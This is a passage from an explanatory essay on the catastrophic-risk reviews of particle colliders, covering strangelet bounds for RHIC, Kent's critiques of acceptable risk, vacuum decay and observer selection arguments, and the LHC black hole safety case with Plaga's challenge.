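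Let p be the chance that one collision between very heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that such collisions would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy over ten billion years. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain about 10¹⁶ p strangelets.

A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars. Spread over ten billion years, that is 2.5 stars a year, which would give

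strangelet explosions per year = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p

Astronomers see about five supernovae per thousand years in a galaxy of this kind. Dar and colleagues argued that astronomers could not have overlooked a new type of explosion that occurred half as often, or 0.0025 times a year. Dividing 0.0025 by 2.5 × 10¹⁶ gives an upper limit of 10⁻¹⁹ on p. Over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ planned collisions, the chance of disaster is below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

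If strangelets consumed stars slowly, the dying stars would not visibly explode, but they would give off extra light. Dar and colleagues got the same limit from the brightness of galaxies, and a limit a hundred times weaker under their most pessimistic assumption about how long a star would take to die. Jaffe and colleagues thought these limits were too cautious. By including iron nuclei and lower energies, they lowered the bound to about 10⁻²¹. Dar and colleagues also found that their safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 50,000 for the lead collisions CERN was planning at thirty times RHIC's beam energy, and they recommended further work before those began.

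### Escaping the bounds

Neither bound is conclusive. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) set out to find their flaws. Kent understood that people who analyse the risks of large disasters often appoint one team to argue that something is safe and another to attack the argument, and he offered his paper as a contribution from the second team.

The lunar bounds fail if strangelets emerge only at low speed, an assumption Jaffe and colleagues called "bizarre". Kent pointed out that the bounds can fail without that assumption. They also fail if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make dangerous strangelets, since too few of those collisions have occurred on the Moon.

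The supernova bound fails if a strangelet lives long enough to stop in solid matter on Earth but decays before it can become part of a star. Any lifetime between about a millionth of a second and a million years meets both conditions. Jaffe and colleagues conceded this after corresponding with Kent and with Walter Wagner, the reader who had asked about black holes. They replied that the required lifetime was near the top of their estimates, and that the strangelets easiest to make would decay much sooner.

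Kent thought the weakest point was the assumption by Dar and colleagues, based on an analogy with ordinary nuclei, that a strangelet survives collisions if it moves at less than a tenth of the speed of light. Their bound depends on the cube of that speed, so if the real threshold were a hundredth of the speed of light, the bound would be a thousand times weaker, at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Kent also suggested that strangelets in space might become harmless by reacting with hydrogen, which makes up most of the gas there, while those on Earth might meet heavier nuclei and grow. Dar and colleagues had themselves identified another way the bound could fail. If strange matter were stable only in lumps lighter than the Earth, every star could have a strange core without anyone noticing. They estimated that this would require the constants of nature to be tuned to one part in 10⁴⁹.

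A strangelet would usually need more than one unusual property to be consistent with the survival of both the Moon and stars. One that decayed too soon to reach a star would still have time to destroy the Moon, while one that emerged only at low speed would leave the Moon intact but still destroy stars. Both could survive if, for instance, only very heavy nuclei made strangelets and the strangelets decayed after a few seconds. Such a combination is possible, and Jaffe and colleagues admitted that no wholly empirical limit was fully satisfactory.

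They replied that a critic who may assume arbitrarily bad physics can defeat any limit, and that defeating a limit does not make the disaster any likelier. The second point is correct, but the argument for safety then has to rely on the remaining evidence, which in this case is theory.

The astronomical evidence was meant to provide some protection in case the theory was wrong. But a claim of one in 50 million requires near-certainty about how strangelets slow down and how long they live. If the theory is wrong enough for negative strangelets to exist, its predictions about their speed and lifetime also deserve less trust. Kent did not try to show that these assumptions are likely to fail.

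### How small is small enough?

In his later paper, Kent asked whether the bounds would be reassuring even if they were valid. He multiplied each by the world's population, then about six billion, to get expected deaths. The supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is consistent with 120 expected deaths, and the weakest usable lunar bound, 10⁻⁵, with 60,000. (The journal version mistakenly doubled the lunar figure, and Kent corrected it in 2015.) Only the strongest lunar bound gives less than one expected death, at about an eighth.

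Most people would ignore a one-in-50-million risk to themselves, which is comparable to an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year. Kent argued that RHIC would impose the risk on everyone at once, and that society usually regards one disaster with many deaths as at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would set the limit at ten or fewer. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who derived the supernova bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the global population. But that multiplication is the ordinary way to compare risks of different sizes, and it would be odd to abandon it only when the number of possible victims is largest.

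Kent then compared the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste, which did not accept an annual risk above one in a million of killing about five people. The world's population was about a billion times larger than five, so a consistent policy would require the risk of killing everyone to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. The supernova bound, spread over ten years, exceeds that limit by a factor of two million. Counting future generations makes the limit stricter. If ten billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, with lifespans of a century, its destruction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit would fall to about 10⁻²² per year.

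Kent accepted that the possibility of life-saving discoveries could justify some risk at RHIC, but not a claim that the risk was negligible. Others feared that such strict limits would stop all progress, but he answered that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could probably have tightened RHIC's bounds a great deal. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, roughly 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent saw no reason why a natural danger should justify an avoidable one. The supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year narrowly fails even this test.

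The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is less secure than the rest of his argument because it is extrapolated across nine orders of magnitude from a rule for waste dumps, and the regulators who wrote that rule may never have meant it to apply so far. The comparison with 120 certain deaths does not depend on this extrapolation, and it is enough to show that the supernova bound could not justify RHIC by itself.

Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to investigate well in advance whether the experiment could meet them, with help from experts who had no stake in it. The judge Richard Posner later raised a similar concern about the Brookhaven committee, and proposed a federal board with the power to forbid dangerous research. Kapusta defended the committee by saying that its members had mostly worked separately and that physicists enjoy attacking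 one another's calculations. Separate work and mutual criticism give some protection against careless errors but less against a shared wish to see the machine run, and Wilczek had already told the public that doomsday was implausible.

### What the reviewers withdrew

The first version of the Brookhaven review gave lunar bounds ten times weaker than those in the table, yet it said that the bounds of 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent remarked that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth.

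He later guessed at how four distinguished physicists came to write this. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, then by their first calculation about 10,000 of them would have formed on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. So the Moon's survival rules out near-certain disaster very firmly. But if RHIC had a one-in-10,000 chance of making a dangerous strangelet, only one would have formed on the Moon on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

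Dar and colleagues made a related mistake when they concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. At their limit, a run of that length would produce one dangerous strangelet on average, which means a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

After Kent's criticisms, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions, acknowledged that short-lived strangelets would invalidate the supernova bound, and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. They now presented the theoretical arguments as sufficient and the astronomical evidence as secondary. This was a proper scientific correction, but Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original.

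### Twenty-five years of collisions

RHIC first collided gold nuclei in 2000. CERN Courier's *Final collisions for the RHIC* (2026) gives 6 February 2026 as the date it stopped running. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success*, Wolfram Fischer, who ran the collider, said his team had raised the number of collisions it could produce well beyond the original design.

This record rules out the worst possibilities, such as a strangelet that appears in one of every billion gold collisions and destroys the planet within days. It adds very little to the bounds that physicists had in 1999. Even if RHIC produced ten times as many gold collisions as planned, or 2 × 10¹², the 3/N rule would give an upper bound of 30% on the chance of disaster in another run of the originally planned size. The weakest usable lunar bound was already about 30,000 times lower.

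The collider's scientific results are a better guide to how far expectations in this area can be trusted. Physicists had expected the hot matter from gold collisions to behave like a gas of weakly interacting particles. *The many lives of RHIC* (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026) reports that by 2005 the experiments had shown it was a nearly perfect liquid, with almost no internal friction. This was a large surprise about quarks in the kind of collision that the safety review had to consider, though it has no direct bearing on whether strange matter is stable or negatively charged.

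A quarter of a century is also too short to exclude a slow disaster. Dar and colleagues had allowed for a strangelet that takes up to billions of years to consume the Earth, and its early growth might be impossible to notice. If a strangelet had consumed the Earth quickly, nobody would have survived to record it.

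## Vacuum decay and the evidence of our own survival

A strangelet would destroy one planet or one star. The Brookhaven reviewers also considered a disaster that would spread further, in which a collision makes empty space change state.

In physics, a vacuum is what remains when every particle is gone. Fields still fill it, including the Higgs field, whose value gives electrons and quarks their masses. Jaffe and colleagues compare the vacuum to water, which can be liquid or solid, because empty space may also have more than one phase. If some other value of the Higgs field has a lower energy, our vacuum is only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway up a hillside. Small knocks leave the ball in the hollow, but a hard enough knock would send it over the rim and into the valley.

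The change would begin in a tiny bubble. Converting the space inside releases energy in proportion to the bubble's volume, while making the wall costs energy in proportion to its area. For a bubble of radius R at rest,

energy = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

where σ is the energy cost per unit area of wall and ε is the energy released per unit volume. The cost dominates in a small bubble, which shrinks and disappears. Beyond a radius of 2σ/ε, each further step outward releases more energy than it costs, so the bubble grows.

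Let σ be the energy per unit area of the bubble's wall and ε the energy released per unit volume inside it. At a radius of 3σ/ε, the energy released equals the energy of the wall, so a bubble of this size can appear by quantum tunnelling without any energy from outside. As the bubble grows, nothing in empty space slows the wall down, so the surplus energy goes into its motion. By the time the bubble is ten times wider, it has released ten times the energy that its wall would have at rest, and the wall is moving at 99.5% of the speed of light. Light from the event would barely outrun the wall, so nobody would have any useful warning. Inside the bubble, particles would have different properties, and matter as we know it could not exist.

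Nobody knows whether our vacuum is metastable. According to *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023), current measurements, extrapolated far beyond any experiment, suggest an instability at around 10¹⁰ GeV, about 700,000 times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The measurements are uncertain enough to allow a much higher energy, or no instability at all.

*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey sent to 105 specialists, 20 of whom replied. The average probability they gave for metastability was 45.6%, but seven gave 10% or less, seven gave 70% or more, and six chose 50%, often to indicate that the answer is currently unknowable. Most agreed that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, predicts metastability, but they disagreed about whether to trust it at the high energies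 involved.

An undisturbed metastable vacuum would probably last far longer than the present age of the universe. *Cosmic Lockdown* (Christie, Joo and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the usual result for the Standard Model. In the paper's toy model of the early universe, a field's interaction with its surroundings made tunnelling even rarer.

The safety question is whether something could trigger the change early. Physicists may have seen this happen on a harmless scale in the laboratory. Liquid helium-3 has two main superfluid forms, and in theory one should not be able to turn into the other, yet experimenters routinely see it happen. *Do cosmic rays account for superfluid 3He transition?* (McClintock, 1984) describes the physicist Anthony Leggett's suggestion that the occasional passing cosmic ray triggers the change.

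### Counting collisions across the universe

In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a future accelerator might trigger vacuum decay. Hut recalls in *Vacuum Stability* that Earth's history could not settle the question, because cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce collisions of only up to about a million GeV, and accelerators might exceed that later this century. Hut and Rees therefore considered collisions between two cosmic rays in space, which reach about 10¹¹ GeV, or seven million times the energy of the LHC. They estimated that some 100,000 such collisions had occurred in our past light cone, which is all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now.

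These distant collisions count as evidence because a vacuum bubble from any of them would have reached us. Speed doesn't weaken this evidence as it did the lunar evidence on strangelets, because a vacuum bubble would expand at nearly the speed of light however fast the colliding particles were moving.

The 1983 paper dealt with elementary particles. Hut extended the argument to heavy nuclei in a talk at Brookhaven that September, and Jaffe and colleagues later updated the numbers for RHIC. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei, at RHIC's energy or above, had occurred in our past light cone. RHIC's planned lifetime total was 2 × 10¹¹, so the chance that it would trigger vacuum decay was at most

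2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

RHIC collides gold, however, and nuclei that heavy are about 100,000 times rarer than iron among cosmic rays. Both nuclei in a collision have to be heavy, so the number of natural collisions falls by the square of that factor, to 10³⁷, and the bound rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. (The formula that Jaffe and colleagues give for the number of collisions also includes a correction for the mass of the nuclei. They seem to have left it out here, and it would weaken the gold bound about thirtyfold.)

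Astronomers had not measured nuclei heavier than iron and nickel at these energies, so Jaffe and colleagues extrapolated from measurements at lower energies. They noted that their estimate could be wrong by many orders of magnitude without changing the conclusion, which is fair given the size of the margin. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) applied the same reasoning to the LHC and estimated that collisions equivalent to 10³¹ of its planned programmes had already occurred in nature.

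### Survivors always find a clean record

These arguments treat our survival as evidence that the collisions were harmless. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected that this evidence is subject to an observer selection effect, because observers can never find a catastrophe of this kind in their own past. If vacuum decay typically sterilised each region of the universe every 10,000 years, almost every region would be dead, but anyone alive to examine the record would be in one of the few surviving regions and would find no trace of disaster. The Moon's survival is better evidence in this respect, because people on Earth might well have lived to notice if something had happened to it.

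Tegmark and Bostrom looked for a fact that would differ between survivors in a dangerous universe and survivors in a safe one. They chose the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, because few regions would survive long enough to produce observers on later ones.

As a simplified case, imagine equal numbers of habitable planets forming 5 billion and 9 billion years after the Big Bang, in regions that suffer a catastrophe once every billion years on average. The chance that a region lasts t billion years is e⁻ᵗ. Observers on the later planets exist only if their region lasts four billion years longer, so they are e⁴, or about 55, times less common. If catastrophes were very rare, the two groups would be about equal in size. Finding oneself on a late planet is therefore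 evidence that catastrophes are rare. The time observers take to evolve doesn't affect this ratio, because it reduces both groups by the same proportion.

Tegmark and Bostrom did this calculation with a published estimate of when habitable planets formed. They concluded with 95% confidence that catastrophes occur less than once every 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence that they occur less than once every 1.1 billion years. They rounded the second result to a limit of one per billion years. Their inputs were uncertain by perhaps 10 or 20%, which is small for this subject.

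To bound the risk from accelerators, they used the Brookhaven review's claim that nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times more often than a collider would. They divided their bound on the natural risk by a thousand and got a risk of at most 10⁻¹² per year, which they called "reassuringly small".

### What Earth's birthday can reveal

Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the argument makes a fundamental error by assuming that a catastrophe at any time since the Big Bang would have prevented us from existing. For example, an asteroid that passed through this part of space six billion years ago could not have hit the Earth, which had not yet formed.

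In the simplified case, catastrophes destroy only existing planets. A planet that formed at 5 billion years and one that formed at 9 billion then have the same chance of lasting long enough for observers to evolve. The two groups of observers are equal in size whether catastrophes are common or rare, so Earth's formation date is not evidence about how often they happen.

Kent's objection applies to most of the dangers that Tegmark and Bostrom listed, including asteroids, nearby supernovae and hostile robots from space. It also applies to black holes and strangelets, which are unlikely to remain nearby until a planet forms. It does not apply to vacuum decay. A region that had decayed before the Earth formed could never have produced the Earth, so the formation date is good evidence about the risk from this one mechanism.

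Tegmark and Bostrom had partly anticipated the problem. They wrote that if a strangelet or black hole destroyed only the planet where it arose, a comparable limit would follow from the fact that no other planet in the solar system has turned into strange matter or a black hole. That evidence doesn't depend on when Earth formed, and it is largely free of selection effects, since we could exist without Mars.

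Kent also disputed the accelerator figure. Under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, natural disasters would be only ten times more frequent than artificial ones. That would make the bound on artificial disasters 10⁻¹⁰ per year, even if the limit of one natural disaster per billion years were correct. He thought it "highly contentious" to call even 10⁻¹² reassuring when the loss would include all future generations. He had earlier used a comparison with radioactive waste to suggest a limit a thousand times lower.

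Neither complaint seriously weakens the case against vacuum decay, because natural collisions outnumber artificial ones by far more than a thousand to one. The bound from Jaffe and colleagues effectively allows one catastrophe in the history of the universe, about 14 billion years. Allowing one every 1.1 billion years instead weakens the bound by a factor of about 12. Even with the correction for the mass of gold nuclei, the risk from RHIC stays below 10⁻²⁴ per year. That satisfies the strictest limit Kent derived, 10⁻²² per year, although his limit was for the loss of the Earth and vacuum decay would destroy much more.

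### Whether survival needs correcting for

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survival is good evidence. On this view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even though they could not have had different evidence.

Thomas mainly argues against a 2010 paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom. It describes a planet where a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. In any one period, the chance of an eruption that people survive is 5%, and the chance of no eruption is 50%. Survivors will therefore find eruptions in about one period out of 11, although the true rate is one in two. It seems to follow that survivors should multiply the rate they observe by 5.5.

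Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion because it ignores how unlikely the survivors were to exist. Suppose the survivors find two eruptions in 22 periods. If the true chance of an eruption in each period were one in two, life would have had about one chance in 500,000 of lasting that long. The record they found is about 5,000 times more probable if the true chance is one in 11, the observed rate, than if it is one in two. The two effects cancel, so the observed rate is the best estimate.

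To test the intuition, Thomas imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth, and who can therefore treat Earth's history as ordinary evidence. A human who knows all the same facts has only one extra piece of information, "I am the human", which seems irrelevant to the risk from volcanoes. Thomas makes the same criticism of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' correction to their bound on natural extinction. The correction allows for the possibility that a species needs a long time to produce anyone able to study its past. Thomas argues that surviving that long is itself evidence of low risk, and that including this evidence brings back the uncorrected estimate.

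This seems right for volcanoes, but it assumes that people should match their expectations to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers will exist, and Thomas expects others to contest that premise. A rival approach begins with someone who doesn't yet know who they are, and in some cases it gives different answers. Vacuum decay also makes the thought experiment harder to apply, because it would kill the Martian too.

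This philosophical dispute changes the bound on vacuum decay by less than a factor of two. Taking the universe's 13.7 billion years at face value, as Thomas's argument would permit, gives a limit of one event per 2 billion years at 99.9% confidence. Tegmark and Bostrom, who corrected for selection, got a limit of one per 1.1 billion years.

### What nature has not tried

Hut and Rees counted collisions between two particles, and Hut later counted collisions between two nuclei. Strumia's analysis explains why a collision between two particles is so unlikely to cause vacuum decay, and why the record of such collisions can't cover every case.

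According to Strumia, pushing the Higgs field over the barrier would take roughly a thousand Higgs bosons overlapping in one tiny region. Two colliding particles might carry enough energy, but the collision would almost never produce such an orderly state. The probability per collision falls exponentially with the number of bosons required, to something like e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴³⁴.

Strumia also thinks that Hut and Rees may have greatly undercounted the natural collisions. Cosmic rays are much more concentrated near their sources, which may be highly magnetised neutron stars or the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. The true number of collisions could be tens of orders of magnitude higher, though astronomers have not identified the sources. Even on the most generous assumptions, fewer than about 10⁶⁹ collisions have reached the relevant energy. Multiplying this by the probability that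 each collision triggers vacuum decay gives an expected total of about 10⁻³⁶⁵ decays. If this is correct, cosmic rays are safe even if our vacuum is metastable, and so are colliders that work in the same way.

Some physicists have questioned whether producing many Higgs bosons at once is as rare as this reasoning assumes. The number of ways to produce them grows so quickly with the number of bosons that, in a rough calculation, the process eventually becomes common, an idea known as Higgsplosion. But the calculation becomes unreliable at about the number of bosons that matters. Strumia cites more recent work that finds the process still exponentially rare. If that work is mistaken, the cosmic-ray record still offers some evidence of safety, provided that enough natural collisions exceeded the instability energy, which is plausible but not certain.

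The record gives no such assurance about a state deliberately assembled from a very large number of particles. Strumia estimates that three cosmic rays may, under favourable assumptions, sometimes have met at the relevant energy, but that a thousand never have. The heat of the early universe does not provide the missing evidence, because high temperatures also raise the barrier that the Higgs field would have to cross. Such an assembled state could avoid the exponential suppression, so the harmlessness of ordinary collisions would not show that it was safe.

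No existing or planned technology comes close to this. The energies involved are hundreds of thousands of times higher than the LHC's. The LHC usually makes Higgs bosons one at a time, and each decays almost immediately. Strumia describes the discussion of artificial triggers as "futuristic and unrealistic speculations", and the instability may not exist. A 2026 update of the paper keeps the conclusion that cosmic-ray collisions are safe.

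Natural experiments therefore give better bounds on the risk from accidents than on the risk from deliberate designs. A collider accident is likely to resemble something that particles have already done by chance many times, but a designer can aim for an arrangement so improbable that chance has never produced it. Superfluid helium-3, a harmless example, may not have existed anywhere in the universe until physicists made it, because it exists only within a few thousandths of a degree of absolute zero, far colder than empty space. Tegmark and Bostrom similarly said that their own bound does not generally apply to disasters that only new technology makes possible.

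The specialists who answered Stone and colleagues disagreed on exactly this point. The survey asked them to assume that the vacuum is metastable and to give the probability that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably make it decay. Eleven of the 20 answered 0%, and four of those argued that if it were possible it would already have happened naturally. Five answered 90% or more, on the grounds that a sufficiently determined civilisation could eventually do anything the laws of physics allow. (The published average of 18.8% must be a mistake, since the individual answers described in the paper imply at least 25%.)

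Strumia's analysis counts against the argument that every possible process must already have occurred in nature. It gives only limited support to the view that people could cause something nature has not, because a process that no physical law forbids may still be beyond anyone's ability to carry out. The known obstacle to triggering vacuum decay deliberately is the extraordinary capability it would require. In the survey by Stone and colleagues, respondents who thought vacuum decay possible generally expected that triggering it would be very difficult even for a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared the press would present the results as a warning about current experiments. Stone and colleagues state that the survey has no bearing on the safety of any existing or planned facility.

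## Black holes and the Large Hadron Collider

In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers dismissed the risk from black holes on the grounds that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make one. But in 2001, according to Johnson (2017) in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, two teams of theorists found that the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN was then building, might be able to make them.

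Under ordinary gravity, the LHC could not make a black hole, because gravity is so weak that two particles would need more than a hundred trillion times the LHC's energy to form one. Some theorists supposed that space has extra dimensions, too small for anyone to have noticed, and that only gravity spreads into them. In three dimensions, halving the distance between two objects makes their gravitational attraction four times stronger. With two extra dimensions, it becomes sixteen times stronger, as long as the distance is smaller than the extra dimensions. Gravity could then be weak at every distance anyone has tested but strong at the tiny distances inside a collision.

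The crossover scale is the distance at which gravity changes from the steep law to the familiar one. *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gives formulas for it. If gravity becomes strong at an energy of 1 TeV, the crossover is near 200 ångströms with three extra dimensions and near half an ångström with four (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the radius of an atom). Other values are possible if the extra dimensions are strongly curved.

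Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes radiate energy. If so, one as small as the LHC could make should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. A CERN safety group relied on this prediction in 2003. The next year William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory of black hole radiation, and Ralf Schützhold questioned whether every black hole must radiate. Nobody had observed the radiation, and Hawking's derivation applied its underlying theory at energies where physicists know that theory fails. Unruh later called the derivation "nonsense" but said the effect was "almost certainly right".

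Ellis and colleagues, CERN's safety group of 2008, still expected any black hole to evaporate through Hawking radiation before it reached the detector walls, but they no longer relied on evaporation alone. Johnson slightly overstates the change in writing that CERN then stopped relying on Hawking radiation.

### Why the Earth's survival is not enough

The second argument is a natural experiment in which the Earth has survived being struck by cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision. Ellis and colleagues estimated that over 3 × 10²² such cosmic rays have struck the Earth, about a hundred thousand times the number of collisions planned for the LHC.

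As with strangelets on the Moon, the difference in speed weakens the comparison with cosmic rays. The LHC could make a black hole that hardly moves, but a 14 TeV black hole made by a cosmic ray would travel at nearly the speed of light, with more than 7,000 times its rest energy. If it had no electric charge, it would interact only through gravity and would hit about one particle while crossing the Earth. Giddings and Mangano estimate that stopping it would take roughly three million kilometres of matter as dense as the Earth, more than 200 times the planet's diameter.

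Most black holes from the LHC would escape too, but a few might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The Earth's long survival is no evidence that those few would be harmless, because any neutral black holes made by cosmic rays would have escaped.

### The layered argument

Giddings and Mangano began with an argument for evaporation that does not depend on Hawking's derivation. Quantum mechanics lets a heavy object decay into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it. A black hole formed from two quarks has no conserved property that the quarks lacked, so it should be able to decay very quickly into ordinary particles.

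If that is wrong and the black holes are stable, most would still start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Any charged object steadily loses energy as it passes through matter. The Earth would stop a singly charged black hole of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop ones much heavier than the LHC could make. Both would have been collecting such black holes for billions of years without visible harm.

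A dangerous black hole would therefore have to be stable and also lose its charge. Physicists expect it to lose its charge, because a strong electric field creates pairs of particles that cancel it (the Schwinger mechanism). But this process relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, and nobody has a consistent theory in which one happens without the other. If both fail, the black hole stays charged and the Sun's survival is again good evidence of safety. Giddings and Mangano still did not rule out a stable, neutral black hole, because the discharge takes place outside the horizon while evaporation involves the horizon itself, so some unknown physics might prevent only evaporation.

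They therefore assumed a stable, neutral black hole trapped in the Earth, and asked how fast it would grow. If it moves at speed v through matter of density ρ and captures everything within a distance r, its mass M grows at the rate

dM/dt = πr²ρv

which is the mass in the tube that it sweeps out each second. At first it can capture a nucleus only where its pull exceeds the electrical forces that hold the nucleus in place. Once its reach exceeds the size of an atom, matter flows in from all sides. Growth is quick while the steep law of gravity applies, and becomes extremely slow once the black hole's reach passes the crossover scale.

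With four or more extra dimensions, that happens before the black hole's reach is as large as an atom, and its reach then takes about 300 billion years to grow to that size. With three, the black hole would need at least six billion years to become dangerous. With two, it might need only some tens of thousands of years, which Giddings and Mangano admitted was too short to be comfortable.

White dwarfs are burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth, which makes them dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. If the black hole were dangerous, it would then consume the star. Old white dwarfs exist, so either nature does not make such black holes or they do no harm.

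### Where the two bounds overlap

The argument is complete only if slow growth in the Earth or the survival of white dwarfs covers every crossover scale. Giddings and Mangano found that growth in the Earth is slow enough if the crossover scale is below about 200 ångströms. At that value, the last phase of growth takes at least three billion years and the phase before it takes about as long, while the Sun has about five billion years left. The survival of white dwarfs rules out stable black holes for crossover scales above about 15 ångströms, because such black holes would destroy a white dwarf in less than about five million years.

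Both times are inversely proportional to the crossover scale in this range, so the same figures give approximate values for other scales:

| Crossover scale (ångströms) | Time to consume the Earth, at least | Time to destroy a white dwarf, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80 billion years | 5 million years |
| 50 | 24 billion years | 1.5 million years |
| 200 | 6 billion years | 400,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1.2 billion years | 75,000 years |

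Between 15 and 200 ångströms, the Earth and white dwarf arguments both apply. Above 200, black holes might destroy the Earth before the Sun dies, but they would have destroyed the white dwarfs long ago. Below 15, Giddings and Mangano claimed no limit from white dwarfs, partly because some of the heaviest black holes would pass through them, but the Earth would be safe for longer than the Sun will shine. The two arguments would leave a gap only if black holes grew about 13 times faster in the Earth than Giddings and Mangano calculated. An error in the white dwarf calculation would matter less, because even if growth near the crossover were 400 times slower, that argument would still apply above about 30 ångströms.

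These margins come on top of worst-case assumptions, which had to be opposite for the Earth and for white dwarfs. To show that the Earth would survive, Giddings and Mangano needed the shortest time in which a black hole could consume it, so they assumed the fastest possible growth, for example by treating the Earth's interior as a fluid free to fall inwards. To show that a white dwarf would have been destroyed, they needed the longest time, so they assumed the slowest growth. Nobody knows exactly how a black hole grows near the crossover scale, and using one best guess for both cases would have given estimates rather than bounds. They therefore assumed that the black hole had the larger plausible reach in the Earth and the smaller one in the star.

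Giddings and Mangano looked for heavy white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields. A strong field drains energy from cosmic rays before they reach the surface. They listed eight suitable stars, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. They also considered the case where the cosmic rays are all iron nuclei, which would make far fewer black holes because each nucleus divides its energy among 56 protons and neutrons. Even then, a suitable white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years.

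Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but they did not give a probability of disaster. Ord and colleagues, who are generally critical of such assessments, praised this one for using several sub-arguments.

Ellis and colleagues, including Mangano, based their section on black holes on this work. They concluded that stable, neutral black holes are either ruled out by the survival of stars or would grow too slowly to matter within the natural lifetime of the solar system. They also reviewed strangelets and vacuum decay, and found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter at the LHC. A second group, Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker, also argued in *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC* (2008) that the danger could be ruled out.

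### A black hole that stars would not notice

If black holes grew more slowly everywhere than Giddings and Mangano assumed, the white dwarfs would be weaker evidence of safety, but the Earth would also be safer. A more serious threat to their argument is a black hole that would devastate the Earth but leave white dwarfs unharmed. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga described one shortly before the LHC started up, in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008). He used a published model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which very small black holes still radiate, but much less than Hawking predicted.

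In Plaga's example, a trapped black hole grows to about a kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. Its radiation is then strong enough to hold back the matter falling in, so it stops growing. It continues to convert 17,000 tonnes of the Earth into radiation every year, a power of about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is 1,300 times the heat flowing out of the Earth's interior, and equivalent to a 12-megaton bomb every second. In a white dwarf, the same black hole would produce about a ten-thousandth of the heat the star already loses. Astronomers would see nothing unusual, so the survival of white dwarfs would not be evidence against such black holes.

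Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on Claimed Risk from Metastable Black Holes*, replied that Plaga's scenario was inconsistent. Hawking's formula gives a black hole of the radius Plaga described a power of about a tenth of a microwatt, 10²³ times less than Plaga claimed. They traced the error to a formula that assumes the ordinary relation between a black hole's mass and radius. Under that relation, a one-kilogram black hole would be many orders of magnitude smaller than the one Plaga described. They also pointed out that a scenario that assumes Hawking radiation is suppressed should not produce far more of it than Hawking predicted.

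Plaga answered that the criticism missed the point, since the model by Casadio and Harms replaces Hawking's formula with a different one. Casadio, Fabi and Harms (2009), in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*, then calculated that black holes from the LHC would either shrink from the start or grow briefly and then evaporate, without becoming dangerous. Plaga accepted the calculation but objected to one input, the length that describes the extra dimension's effect on gravity. The paper had set it at one micrometre, although experiments allowed anything up to 44. According to Plaga, growth becomes catastrophic above about 15 micrometres.

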